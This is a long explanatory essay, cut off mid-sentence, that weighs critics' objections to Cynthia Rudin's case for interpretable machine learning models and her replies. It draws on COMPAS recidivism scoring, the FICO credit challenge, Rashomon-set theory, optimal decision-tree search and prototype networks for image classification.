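# Objections to Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models, and her replies

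## What Rudin argued in 2019

Courts, hospitals and lenders use machine learning models, which are fitted to past data instead of having their rules written by hand, to predict who will commit another crime, fall ill or default on a loan. Often neither the official who reads a prediction nor the person it concerns can see how the model arrived at it. Researchers in explainable AI respond by leaving the model as it is and adding a separate explanation of its output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is a mistake wherever the stakes are high. She wants designers to build models that people can understand in the first place.

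Rudin first made the case in a short 2018 workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A longer journal version, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, followed in 2019. It contains five complaints about explained black boxes, two policy proposals and a list of obstacles that Rudin concedes.

### Terms

Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any person to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or if its owner keeps its workings secret. Some models meet both conditions. Outsiders can see which variables a complicated but open model uses and can study its parts, but they may not even be able to run test queries on a secret one. Rudin's leading example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. From its documentation,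 she judges COMPAS to be secret but not especially complicated. She adds that an owner who wants secrecy has a reason to make a model complicated, since a rival could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

An interpretable model is one whose designers constrain its form so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. The constraint depends on the subject. For tabular data (rows and columns with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests), it is often sparsity, or having few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In other cases it may be a law of physics, or a requirement that predicted risk never falls as some variable rises. Rudin, Chen and colleagues kept this definition in their 2021 survey of the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and made it the survey's first principle.

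A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. Three kinds come up throughout the dispute:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a small, simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of a single case.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.
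- A saliency map, of the kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), highlights the areas of an image that count most towards a given label.

Rudin's 2019 article criticizes the general practice of explaining black-box models and doesn't name LIME or SHAP. The 2021 survey names both in a footnote, where Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model needs neither because anyone can already see which variables it uses and how.

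### Five complaints about explained black boxes

Rudin first disputes the belief that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other, which makes explanation seem necessary. Lundberg and Lee start from this belief, writing of a "tension" between the two. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, drew the trade-off as a smooth curve in a 2016 call for research. Rudin objects that the curve was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also questions what a fair version would compare, since comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would prove little about interpretability. She grants that complex models have had a clear advantage on images, speech and some language tasks, but she denies that the trade-off is a general law and claims that the difference is usually small on tabular data with meaningful features. Her theoretical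 argument is that when data are limited, a large set of different models is often about equally accurate. She calls this the Rashomon set and argues that a large one probably includes some simple models.

Part of this complaint is that benchmarks hold the dataset fixed, whereas an analyst on a real project looks at the results, repairs the data and tries again. Rudin came to her position through such a project, which tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, accounting records going back to the 1890s and a new inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice problems in the data and reprocess them. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports on a keynote that she opened with this story. The evidence is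 one project, recounted by a participant, and it supports her point about the working process better than it supports any claim about two finished models on the same data.

The second complaint is about fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. If an explanation reproduces what the black box computes in every case, it could make the predictions itself, and if people can understand it, nobody needs the black box. If it differs from the black box in some cases, it is wrong about those cases, and a person who has only the explanation cannot tell which ones they are. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a rejected loan applicant cannot know whether her case is in that 10%. Rudin concludes that one cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either. The last step is the weakest,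 because even when the explanation is poor, there may be other grounds for relying on the model, such as its record on new cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented one of the explanation methods, had already accepted part of Rudin's argument. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they aimed only for a match on cases close to the one being explained. Defenders of post-hoc explanation disagree with Rudin about whether such a partial match is good enough.

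Even if an explanation model always gives the same answer as the original model, it may use different features. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history and leave race out, but both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. An explanation model could therefore predict the scores well with a rule that includes race, and wrongly attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to his being black, when the original model has no such variable. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake in 2016, when it approximated COMPAS with its own formula and concluded that the system was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct the score from Florida data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They found that it seems to depend nonlinearly on age, contrary to both its documentation and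 ProPublica's assumption. After subtracting the age curve, they saw no necessary dependence on race beyond what age and criminal history carry. Their reconstruction is also an inference about a secret formula, and they acknowledge that only the owner could confirm it. Rudin would call approximations of a model's output "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for something that follows the model's own calculation.

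Rudin's third complaint is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one showing the areas that count towards the label "husky" and the other showing those that count towards "flute". The Morning Paper, a blog on computer-science research, remarked in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), its post on Rudin's article, that the two maps look very similar. A viewer learns which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them, and much the same map would accompany a right answer and an absurd one. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says that a house's price comes from its roof and back yard, without comparing them to the roofs and yards of similar houses. Rudin also criticises researchers for illustrating their methods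 only with images that the network labelled correctly, which hides the problem.

The fourth complaint is that people cannot easily combine a black box with facts from outside its database. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, so the judge has to account for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed the secret score in 2016 on the ground that it was only advisory. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that a judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age or past crimes cannot weigh, say, a new drug treatment programme against them. She can ignore the score and rely on her own judgment alone, or she can more or less follow it, in which case the score determines the outcome even though it was supposed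 to be advisory. Publishing the formula would solve this for a model that is simple but secret, but would help much less for one too complicated to follow.

Finally, Rudin argues that a black box with an explanation attached creates a complicated decision process in which people can easily make mistakes. An analyst must troubleshoot two models, and when something looks wrong, it is hard to tell which is at fault. Data entry adds to the risk. Rudin says the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 items and assumes a 1% rate of typing errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a 130-item form has none is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms contain at least one. For a model with five typed inputs, the figure is about 5%.

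Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, rejects the count of 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 article that used that figure, equivant insisted that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the other items record a defendant's needs. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin, Wang and Coker conceded that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The figures of six and 26 may be compatible, because the documented formula combines two ages with a few subscales, each based on several questionnaire items. With 26 typed items, the chance of at least one error on a form drops to about 23%. That is still many forms, although an error does harm only if it changes the score enough to matter. People can also mistype data for a transparent model. Rudin, Wang and Coker themselves mention a case in which bad data in a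 transparent scoring system led to the release of someone who then committed a murder while on bail. They argue that errors are easier to find in a simple model and that defendants can check a transparent one.

### Two proposals for policy

As Rudin describes it, European data protection law offers at most a right to an explanation and does not make clear whether the explanation must be accurate. She proposed two stronger rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She expected this to end the sale of secret recidivism models and possibly of some credit-scoring models. She also warned that too broad a rule could drive companies out of areas where their work benefits society.

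The Morning Paper's post pointed out within months that the rule had a practical flaw, because it is very hard to prove that no interpretable model exists. A regulator could enforce the rule once somebody had produced an equally accurate interpretable model, but a company acting in good faith could never be certain beforehand that it complied. The post suggested asking companies for evidence of a diligent search instead.

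Rudin's second, weaker rule avoids the problem. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She thought this might have much the same effect as the first rule, since buyers would see how little the black box added. But it depends on honest effort, because a company that built its interpretable model carelessly would report low accuracy and make its black box look necessary.

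Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, extend the idea behind Rudin's 2019 mandate to criminal law. They propose a presumption in favour of "glass box" AI, their term for fully interpretable systems, and would require the government to justify any exception. This settles who has to produce the evidence, which the mandate had left unclear. They take no position on whether courts should use AI at all.

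### Limits and conceded obstacles

Rudin confined her argument to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as examples of low-stakes uses. Rudin accepted that even in high-stakes work, a black box can be used during development to show what accuracy is attainable. The 2021 survey also exempted output that a person can check and correct, such as the outline of a heart chamber on a scan, but it did not exempt self-driving cars. Rudin held the same view in August 2026, when she told an interviewer that black boxes are generally fine where errors matter little or a human can fix them afterwards (AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, 2026).

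She also declined to give a single definition of interpretability, which makes her position harder to test. In 2019 she wrote that in her work across healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. But the more freely designers can choose what counts as interpretable in their field, the more easily they can claim that an interpretable model exists, so critics have more difficulty producing a counterexample.

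Of the reasons people keep choosing black boxes, Rudin took company profits most seriously, and in the workshop paper she saw policy as the only way around them. A firm that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could work out the answer from a three-line rule. People who profit from a model often do not suffer when it fails. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter, a company whose secret model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while residents were finding ash on their cars. Rudin acknowledged that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to disclose it.

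Another obstacle is the effort of building interpretable models, which takes knowledge of the subject, hard computation and analysts with training that many organisations lack. Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions the extra time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. She also reports a belief that black boxes uncover hidden patterns in data, and replies that a transparent model might well uncover the same patterns and let people see them. This was a conjecture in 2019, and it has to be checked for each problem.

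Some critics argue that simple models lose accuracy or take too much work to find. Others doubt that Rudin's approach can extend to images, language and very large models. Still others maintain that explanations of black boxes are useful even when imperfect.

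## Accuracy on tabular data and the cost of finding simple models

Critics of Rudin's case for interpretable models on tabular data can deny that simple models predict as well as complex ones, or they can accept that good simple models exist but argue that computers take too long to find them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Rudin's own group, and much of it comes from two datasets, one on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and one from the credit-scoring company FICO on borrowers.

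### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's 2019 article compares COMPAS with a model short enough to memorise. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The algorithm CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) derived these rules from the Broward County data. On that data, the rules produced about as many false alarms and missed arrests as COMPAS did.

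Matching COMPAS does not show that an interpretable model can match the best black box, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, without a standard machine learning algorithm. Rudin supports that broader claim with other studies, including one she published with Zeng and Ustun in 2017 and one by Tollenaar and van der Heijden from 2013. She reports that in these studies standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well, across several definitions of recidivism and types of crime.

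In 2020 the *Harvard Data Science Review* published *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* with six commentaries and a rejoinder. In the main article, Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that transparency should come before other forms of fairness. People can debate a model more easily when they can see it, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. The three also thought it unfair in itself to decide someone's liberty by a calculation that nobody outside the company that made it can check. They saw no need to reward companies with secrecy, since academics have always been willing to build recidivism models for the courts for free.

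Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responding for the company that owns COMPAS, wrote that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring logic, as quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker's rejoinder. They also accused Rudin and her coauthors of confusing the complexity of a method with the complexity of a model, and doubted that the search procedure behind CORELS was simple. Rudin and her coauthors replied that "every agency" does not include the defendant, and that only the finished model has to be simple, because a judge can read three rules regardless of what software found them. The company had described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard weighted sum of factors, on a small set of transformed features. Rudin and her coauthors asked why courts needed to buy such a model from anyone. They welcomed the news that the company was trying to make its model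 public under a patent.

The other commentators' views were closer to the authors'. Brandon Garrett, in *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, praised their reconstruction of the score. Sarah Desmarais thought COMPAS was getting too much attention when less flawed tools existed. Greg Ridgeway objected that COMPAS assesses needs as well as risks, as its vendor, equivant, also says in *Risk/Needs Assessments*. The authors asked whether that takes more than 130 questions, some of them about relatives' crimes. Shawn Bushway worried that scores built on criminal history leave out changes in a person's life, such as joining a re-entry programme. The authors agreed and said they had never wanted decisions to depend on age and criminal record alone, but added that reliable data on such programmes often do not exist.

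In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova argued that fairness may require giving up some simplicity, and that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She pointed to studies of health insurance and facial analysis in which simple statistics on a system's output had exposed unfairness. Rudin and her coauthors replied that an interpretable model often does make bias easier to find, and that ProPublica would probably not have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. This reply addresses suspicions about hidden variables, but not skewed data. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, a three-rule model fitted to arrest records will reproduce the skew, and reading the rules will not reveal it.

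None of the objections that the rejoinder answers is that COMPAS predicts better than the simple models.

### The FICO competition

In 2018 FICO, with Google and several universities, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on credit data. Rudin says entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model and received a recognition award, as the team reported in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

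The team had not expected to lose any accuracy. They reasoned in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that each of the 23 features was already meaningful to people, so an algorithm did not have to construct useful features from raw data. Their two-layer additive risk model groups the features into categories such as late payments, computes a risk score for each category, and combines those scores into a final one.

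Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared this model with others on ten test folds, which are different portions of the data held back for testing. The table gives five of their seven results. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees (a weighted sum of many trees) | 72.3% | 0.789 |
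| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the table is evidence that the interpretable model was about as accurate as the others, but not that it was more accurate. Even simpler models came close. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%, as did a generalized additive model that used 11 of the features and added up a separate curve for each. The tree relies entirely on combinations of features, which the additive model doesn't use.

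Models with similar scores also relied on different features. When the researchers scrambled the feature that measures how much available credit each borrower has used, the error measure rose by 23% for logistic regression but did not change for the two-layer model.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues regard FICO as an especially telling case, because the organisers had assumed that accurate interpretable models did not exist for it. But the data may also have favoured simple models. The borrowers seem to come from a group at high risk of default, and no method in the comparison was much more than 74% accurate. Rudin's own theory predicts that simple models will do well on data this noisy.

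In their essay on the competition, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Joanna Radin ask whether people elsewhere are also using black boxes they do not need. A data blogger at Skeptric, in *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), called the essay hyperbolic for claiming that interpretable models always do as well as black boxes, and preferred the more careful wording of *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. In that paper, Rudin and David Carlson advise analysts to try several algorithms and choose the simplest if all perform similarly after tuning. They say a neural network may be the better choice if the differences are large or the data are raw measurements.

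Published comparisons may not settle how often each case arises. Rudin complained in 2019 that reviewers reject papers reporting small gains, which encourages researchers to pick datasets that show a gap and to tune rival methods badly. Researchers who hope to show no gap can also choose their datasets selectively.

### Why many good models should include simple ones

In 2019 Rudin only suspected that large Rashomon sets, meaning large sets of about equally accurate models, were common enough to explain such results. She later looked for proofs. She told AIhub that she had struggled to convince people with experiments and that a mathematical proof is harder to argue with.

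Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave a geometric argument, which Rudin, Zhong and colleagues summarise. The argument represents each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model lies within some distance δ of a simple one. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, because the model at its centre has a simple model within δ of it. If four balls fit, at least four simple models are about as accurate as the best complex ones. Mathematicians call the closeness assumption a covering condition and the largest number of balls that fit a packing number.

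The guarantee depends on δ. If an analyst insists on simpler models, the nearest one tends to be further away, so δ is larger and fewer balls fit. If none fit, there is no guarantee. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend the closeness assumption by arguing that shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. However, that deeper tree may be far too large to read. They say that a tree about five levels deep often matches boosted trees on tabular data, but this is an observation about datasets and does not follow from the geometry.

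A second piece of theory tries to explain why Rashomon sets are large to begin with. Two defendants with identical records may turn out differently, so no model that sees only the records can be right about both. In a 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues traced a path from this kind of noise to simpler models:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to another.
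2. With more variance, the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases grows, so it becomes easier to overfit, that is, to learn accidents of the sample.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting, for instance by testing on held-back data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. Within that simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best. The covering argument then suggests that even simpler models will do about as well.

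A standard bound in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* helps explain why the switch in step 3 is worthwhile. For a class of |F| models and n training cases, with 95% probability no model's true error exceeds its training error by more than √((ln|F| + ln 20) / 2n). With 1,000 cases, the limit is about 7 percentage points for a class of a thousand models and about 12 points for a class of a trillion, so the analyst risks much less by choosing from the smaller class. With 100,000 cases, the limits shrink to about 0.7 and 1.2 points, a difference of only about half a point. The bound is only an upper limit and doesn't account for noise, but it suggests that Rudin's argument should weaken as datasets grow. She made a similar point to AIhub, saying that in many high-stakes problems the data are too noisy to support complex models.

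Rudin, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has exceptions. If a complicated rule determines every outcome with no randomness, the Rashomon set can be tiny, and a simple model may lose accuracy. Low noise does not always have this effect, since almost any method classifies handwritten digits well because they are easy to tell apart. They also concede that approximating an already chosen model will usually involve a trade-off, because that model's outputs contain no noise. This difficulty affects post-hoc explanations, but not necessarily simple models fitted directly to real outcomes.

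Rudin, Wang and Coker had used the same distinction to answer Chouldechova on fairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had argued in 2019 that simplicity creates inequity. Their argument starts from a complex function that the simple model has to approximate. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied that an analyst need not start from that function and may be able to find a model in the Rashomon set that is both simple and fair. Analysts still have to check whether such a model exists for each dataset.

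It is also unclear how generally the theorems apply. The 2024 paper describes the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as proven "in specific cases", but Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that her group's results hold under very general conditions. She added that her students are working on proofs for other kinds of noise.

Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. Rudin's comparisons mostly use boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. Its developers reported in 2025 that it beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. If so, a simple model that matches boosted trees may not match the best available black box. An average lead across benchmarks may still disappear on outcomes as noisy as rearrest or loan default, as Rudin's theory predicts. A fair test would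 compare a model like TabPFN with a well-optimised sparse model on those problems.

### The price of searching

Even if an accurate simple model exists, somebody has to find it. For models such as trees and rule lists, Rudin's algorithms look for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size is the number of leaves or rules, and λ is the amount of training error the analyst would accept to make the model one part smaller. Suppose λ is 0.01. A tree with 7 leaves and 28% error scores 0.28 + 0.07 = 0.35, while a tree with 20 leaves and 26% error scores 0.26 + 0.20 = 0.46, so the algorithm prefers the smaller tree. The larger one would win only if λ were below about 0.0015. An analyst who sets λ high is therefore choosing to give up some accuracy for brevity.

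Finding the best tree of limited size is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every dataset as the problem grows. For scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, the number of possible models grows quickly with the number of features. If each of ten features can receive any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21¹⁰ possible systems, or about 17 trillion.

The usual way around this is to use a greedy algorithm. CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, splits the data on the single most useful question, then repeats the process on each part without reconsidering earlier splits. It is fast, but it can miss patterns that appear only when two features are taken together. If an outcome depends on whether two features agree, neither may look useful alone, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for splitting on either first. According to INFORMS, Rudin argued in her 2026 keynote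 that researchers had mistaken the limits of such algorithms for the limits of simple models.

CORELS searches for the best rule list using branch and bound, which eliminates most candidates without evaluating them. Suppose λ, the penalty per rule, is 0.01 and the algorithm has found a list that scores 0.35. A list of 35 rules scores at least 0.35 even if it makes no mistakes, so the algorithm can ignore every list with 35 or more rules. It can also reject lists by their opening rules, because later rules cannot change the cases that earlier ones have decided. If the first six rules misclassify 30% of all cases, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.36, so the algorithm drops all those lists at once. CORELS also uses fast low-level code and stores intermediate results.

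Rudin reports that, with these methods, CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, and a related algorithm, GOSDT, found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds. Another program, RiskSLIM, takes a few minutes to build a scoring system with a moderate number of variables, whereas one of her collaborators had spent months trying to build one by hand. So NP-hardness does not rule out quick answers on particular datasets, although these times exclude the work of preparing the data and deciding what counts as interpretable. Rudin's reply on cost, that a flawed model is more expensive than an analyst's time, applies mainly to that work.

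In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin (2025), acknowledge that exact methods still struggle with hundreds or thousands of features and with deep trees. They found that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the first few levels on the assumption that everything below will be greedy, then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. They report that it runs more than 100 times as fast as the best exact methods, with negligible loss of performance.

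SPLIT is not guaranteed to find the optimal model. Rudin argued in 2019 that when an algorithm does not find the optimum, an analyst cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the search or from the limits placed on the model. SPLIT brings back some of that uncertainty, though it provably never scores worse on the training data than a comparable greedy method.

Even tree specialists disagree about whether a better search is worth the trouble. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison up to that time, on 109 real datasets. They work at Delft University of Technology, outside Rudin's group, but they also develop optimal-tree algorithms. On average, optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than greedy ones, provided the researchers tuned the size limit properly. As the data increased, greedy trees with no depth limit matched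 or beat the optimal trees on accuracy, but they were much larger. The extra search is therefore of considerable benefit to an organisation that needs a tree people can read, but of little benefit to one that cares only about accuracy. The study supports Rudin's complaint about judging simple models by CART, but because it compares trees only with other trees, it cannot show that the best small tree matches a black box.

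Rudin now wants algorithms to return the whole Rashomon set, so that experts can pick a model that suits them without starting a new search after every objection. For the Broward County data, her group's software lets users explore the 1,365 best sparse trees. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues admit that computing such a set takes much more computation than finding one optimal model. They say their programs finish in minutes on most problems of reasonable size and can use a sample instead when the set is too big. SPLIT's inventors have extended their method to approximate these sets faster, and Rudin told AIhub that some of her students are still looking for practical ways to compute them.

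## Images, language and very large models

Rudin's case on tabular data depends on columns that already mean something to people. Critics don't expect her approach to extend to images and sound, because a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, accept much of her argument for structured data and think designers should favour interpretable models there. They doubt that these models can also match black boxes on images and sounds, where deep neural networks perform better. They add that interpretable models tend to take a lot of labour and to suit only one application.

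Rudin and colleagues respond by changing what interpretability requires. For photographs, they drop sparsity, since using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand, and ask instead for a neural network whose intermediate steps people can inspect visually. In their survey, they distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. They usually prefer full interpretability for tabular data but accept partial interpretability for images, and they maintain that these image networks lose no accuracy even on the hardest benchmarks.

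### How a prototype network classifies a bird

The best-known example is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built with Rudin as a coauthor. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. It labels a new photograph as follows:

1. A convolutional network, the usual kind for image classification, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing that part of the picture.
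2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a small patch of a training photograph, so a person can look at the patch.
3. It converts the squared distance d² between the two lists into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. Smaller distances give higher scores.
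4. For each prototype it keeps only the best of the 49 scores. The position of that cell shows where in the photograph the match lies.
5. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

In the team's main example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against one of its wing. Ignoring ε, those scores correspond to distances of about 0.039 and 0.112, so the head match is nearly three times closer.

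Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The second moves each prototype onto the nearest cell from a real photograph of its species, so that the prototype can be shown as a patch of that photograph. The third readjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and the wrong species towards zero, which discourages reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

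Unlike a saliency map, ProtoPNet also shows what each region resembled and how much the resemblance counted. It calculates its prediction from these comparisons, so Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations does not apply to them. But they cover only steps 2 to 5. In step 1, a network with millions of parameters determines which patches end up close together, and no one can follow that step by reading the network.

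Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet with the same underlying networks without prototypes, using cropped photographs:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes improved accuracy in two cases and reduced it in four. The largest loss, 3.5 percentage points, raised the error rate from 18.5% to 22%, which is nearly a fifth more mistakes. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best rivals on cropped images, but left a reader with 30 prototypes per species to examine. On uncropped photographs, a combined network reached 80.8%, against 86.5% for the best rival the team lists.

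The 2021 survey cites this paper among its evidence that interpretable vision networks do not sacrifice accuracy. The figures support the weaker claim that the loss is small and sometimes absent. They are also some evidence that Sokol and Flach were somewhat too pessimistic, at least about images of birds.

Rudin has since applied the method to medicine. In *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she told Quanta Magazine that her group set out to prove that interpretable models for mammograms could match black boxes. She said the group had lost no accuracy against the benchmarks in computer vision. Her students then adapted the design to brain-wave recordings from critically ill patients within a couple of months. In *Beyond the black box* (2024), she told the optics society SPIE that her lab also had interpretable networks for heart signals from wearable devices.

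### Similarity to a network and similarity to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Critics have focused on the third. If the network counts two image patches as similar for reasons that no person would recognise, showing someone the two patches misleads them.

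In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that ProtoPNet can match a prototype to the wrong part of a bird. Their first experiment used a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly, sensibly matching the bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for people to see. The network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score.

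That result depends on deliberately crafted noise, but the team's second experiment involved no attacker. The team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources, and trained new networks. On compressed test photographs of those species, the matches looked reasonable. When the team used the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy also fell. The networks had been relying partly on compression artefacts, which the displayed patches did not reveal.

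A hospital that pools scans from several machines could have the same problem, and a flaw in a mammogram is much harder to notice than a head matched to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues still present their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations from ProtoPNet and three other methods help people, running 19 studies with 950 online participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73% of the correct predictions but also 54% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate species, with the names hidden, and chose the correct one 54.5% of the time,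 compared with 25% by chance.

On the same task, participants reached 71.2% accuracy with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces saliency maps. This is awkward for Rudin, although both figures come from images that the models had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, accuracy with GradCAM fell to about chance, and the study has no matching figure for ProtoPNet. In the first task, participants accepted 67% of wrong predictions with GradCAM and 54% with ProtoPNet.

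Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoPNet's own scores. But their p-values are consistent with a sample of only about ten, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The participants also saw a simplified display without scores or weights, and they were not bird experts. An expert in the relevant field, such as a radiologist comparing tumours, might do better.

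One finding favours Rudin. Participants said that, to give up explanations, they would want the unexplained model to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet's worst loss of accuracy is well within what they would accept. But the explanations they valued so highly had not reliably helped them spot mistakes.

### Repairs from Rudin's group

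A single patch is ambiguous, because it does not show whether the network is matching colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, including Rudin, 2023) replaces each prototype with a ball in the network's internal space. Every training patch inside the ball counts as equally similar, so the system can display several patches and the viewer can work out what they share. In one example, ProtoPNet appears to recognise a male hummingbird by its red throat. The extra patches suggest that the prototype represents the grey head and its transition to the body, whatever the colour of the throat.

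The change made little difference to accuracy. To test whether it helped people, the team showed participants explanations for a network's top two species and asked which one the network had chosen. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with the new version and 51.5% with the original ProtoPNet. The original result was not significantly better than guessing, so Rudin's own group had confirmed that untrained people get little from the original explanations, at least when the choice is close. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that viewers of the new version must still infer the meaning, and that in mammography there may be no words for it.

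By 2025 the group had turned to what users can do once they spot a bad prototype. Retraining the network can take days and may not remove the fault. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, extended the Rashomon set to images. They keep the convolutional network and the prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights w. Near the best weights w\*, the training loss is approximately a quadratic function, so the good models are those that satisfy

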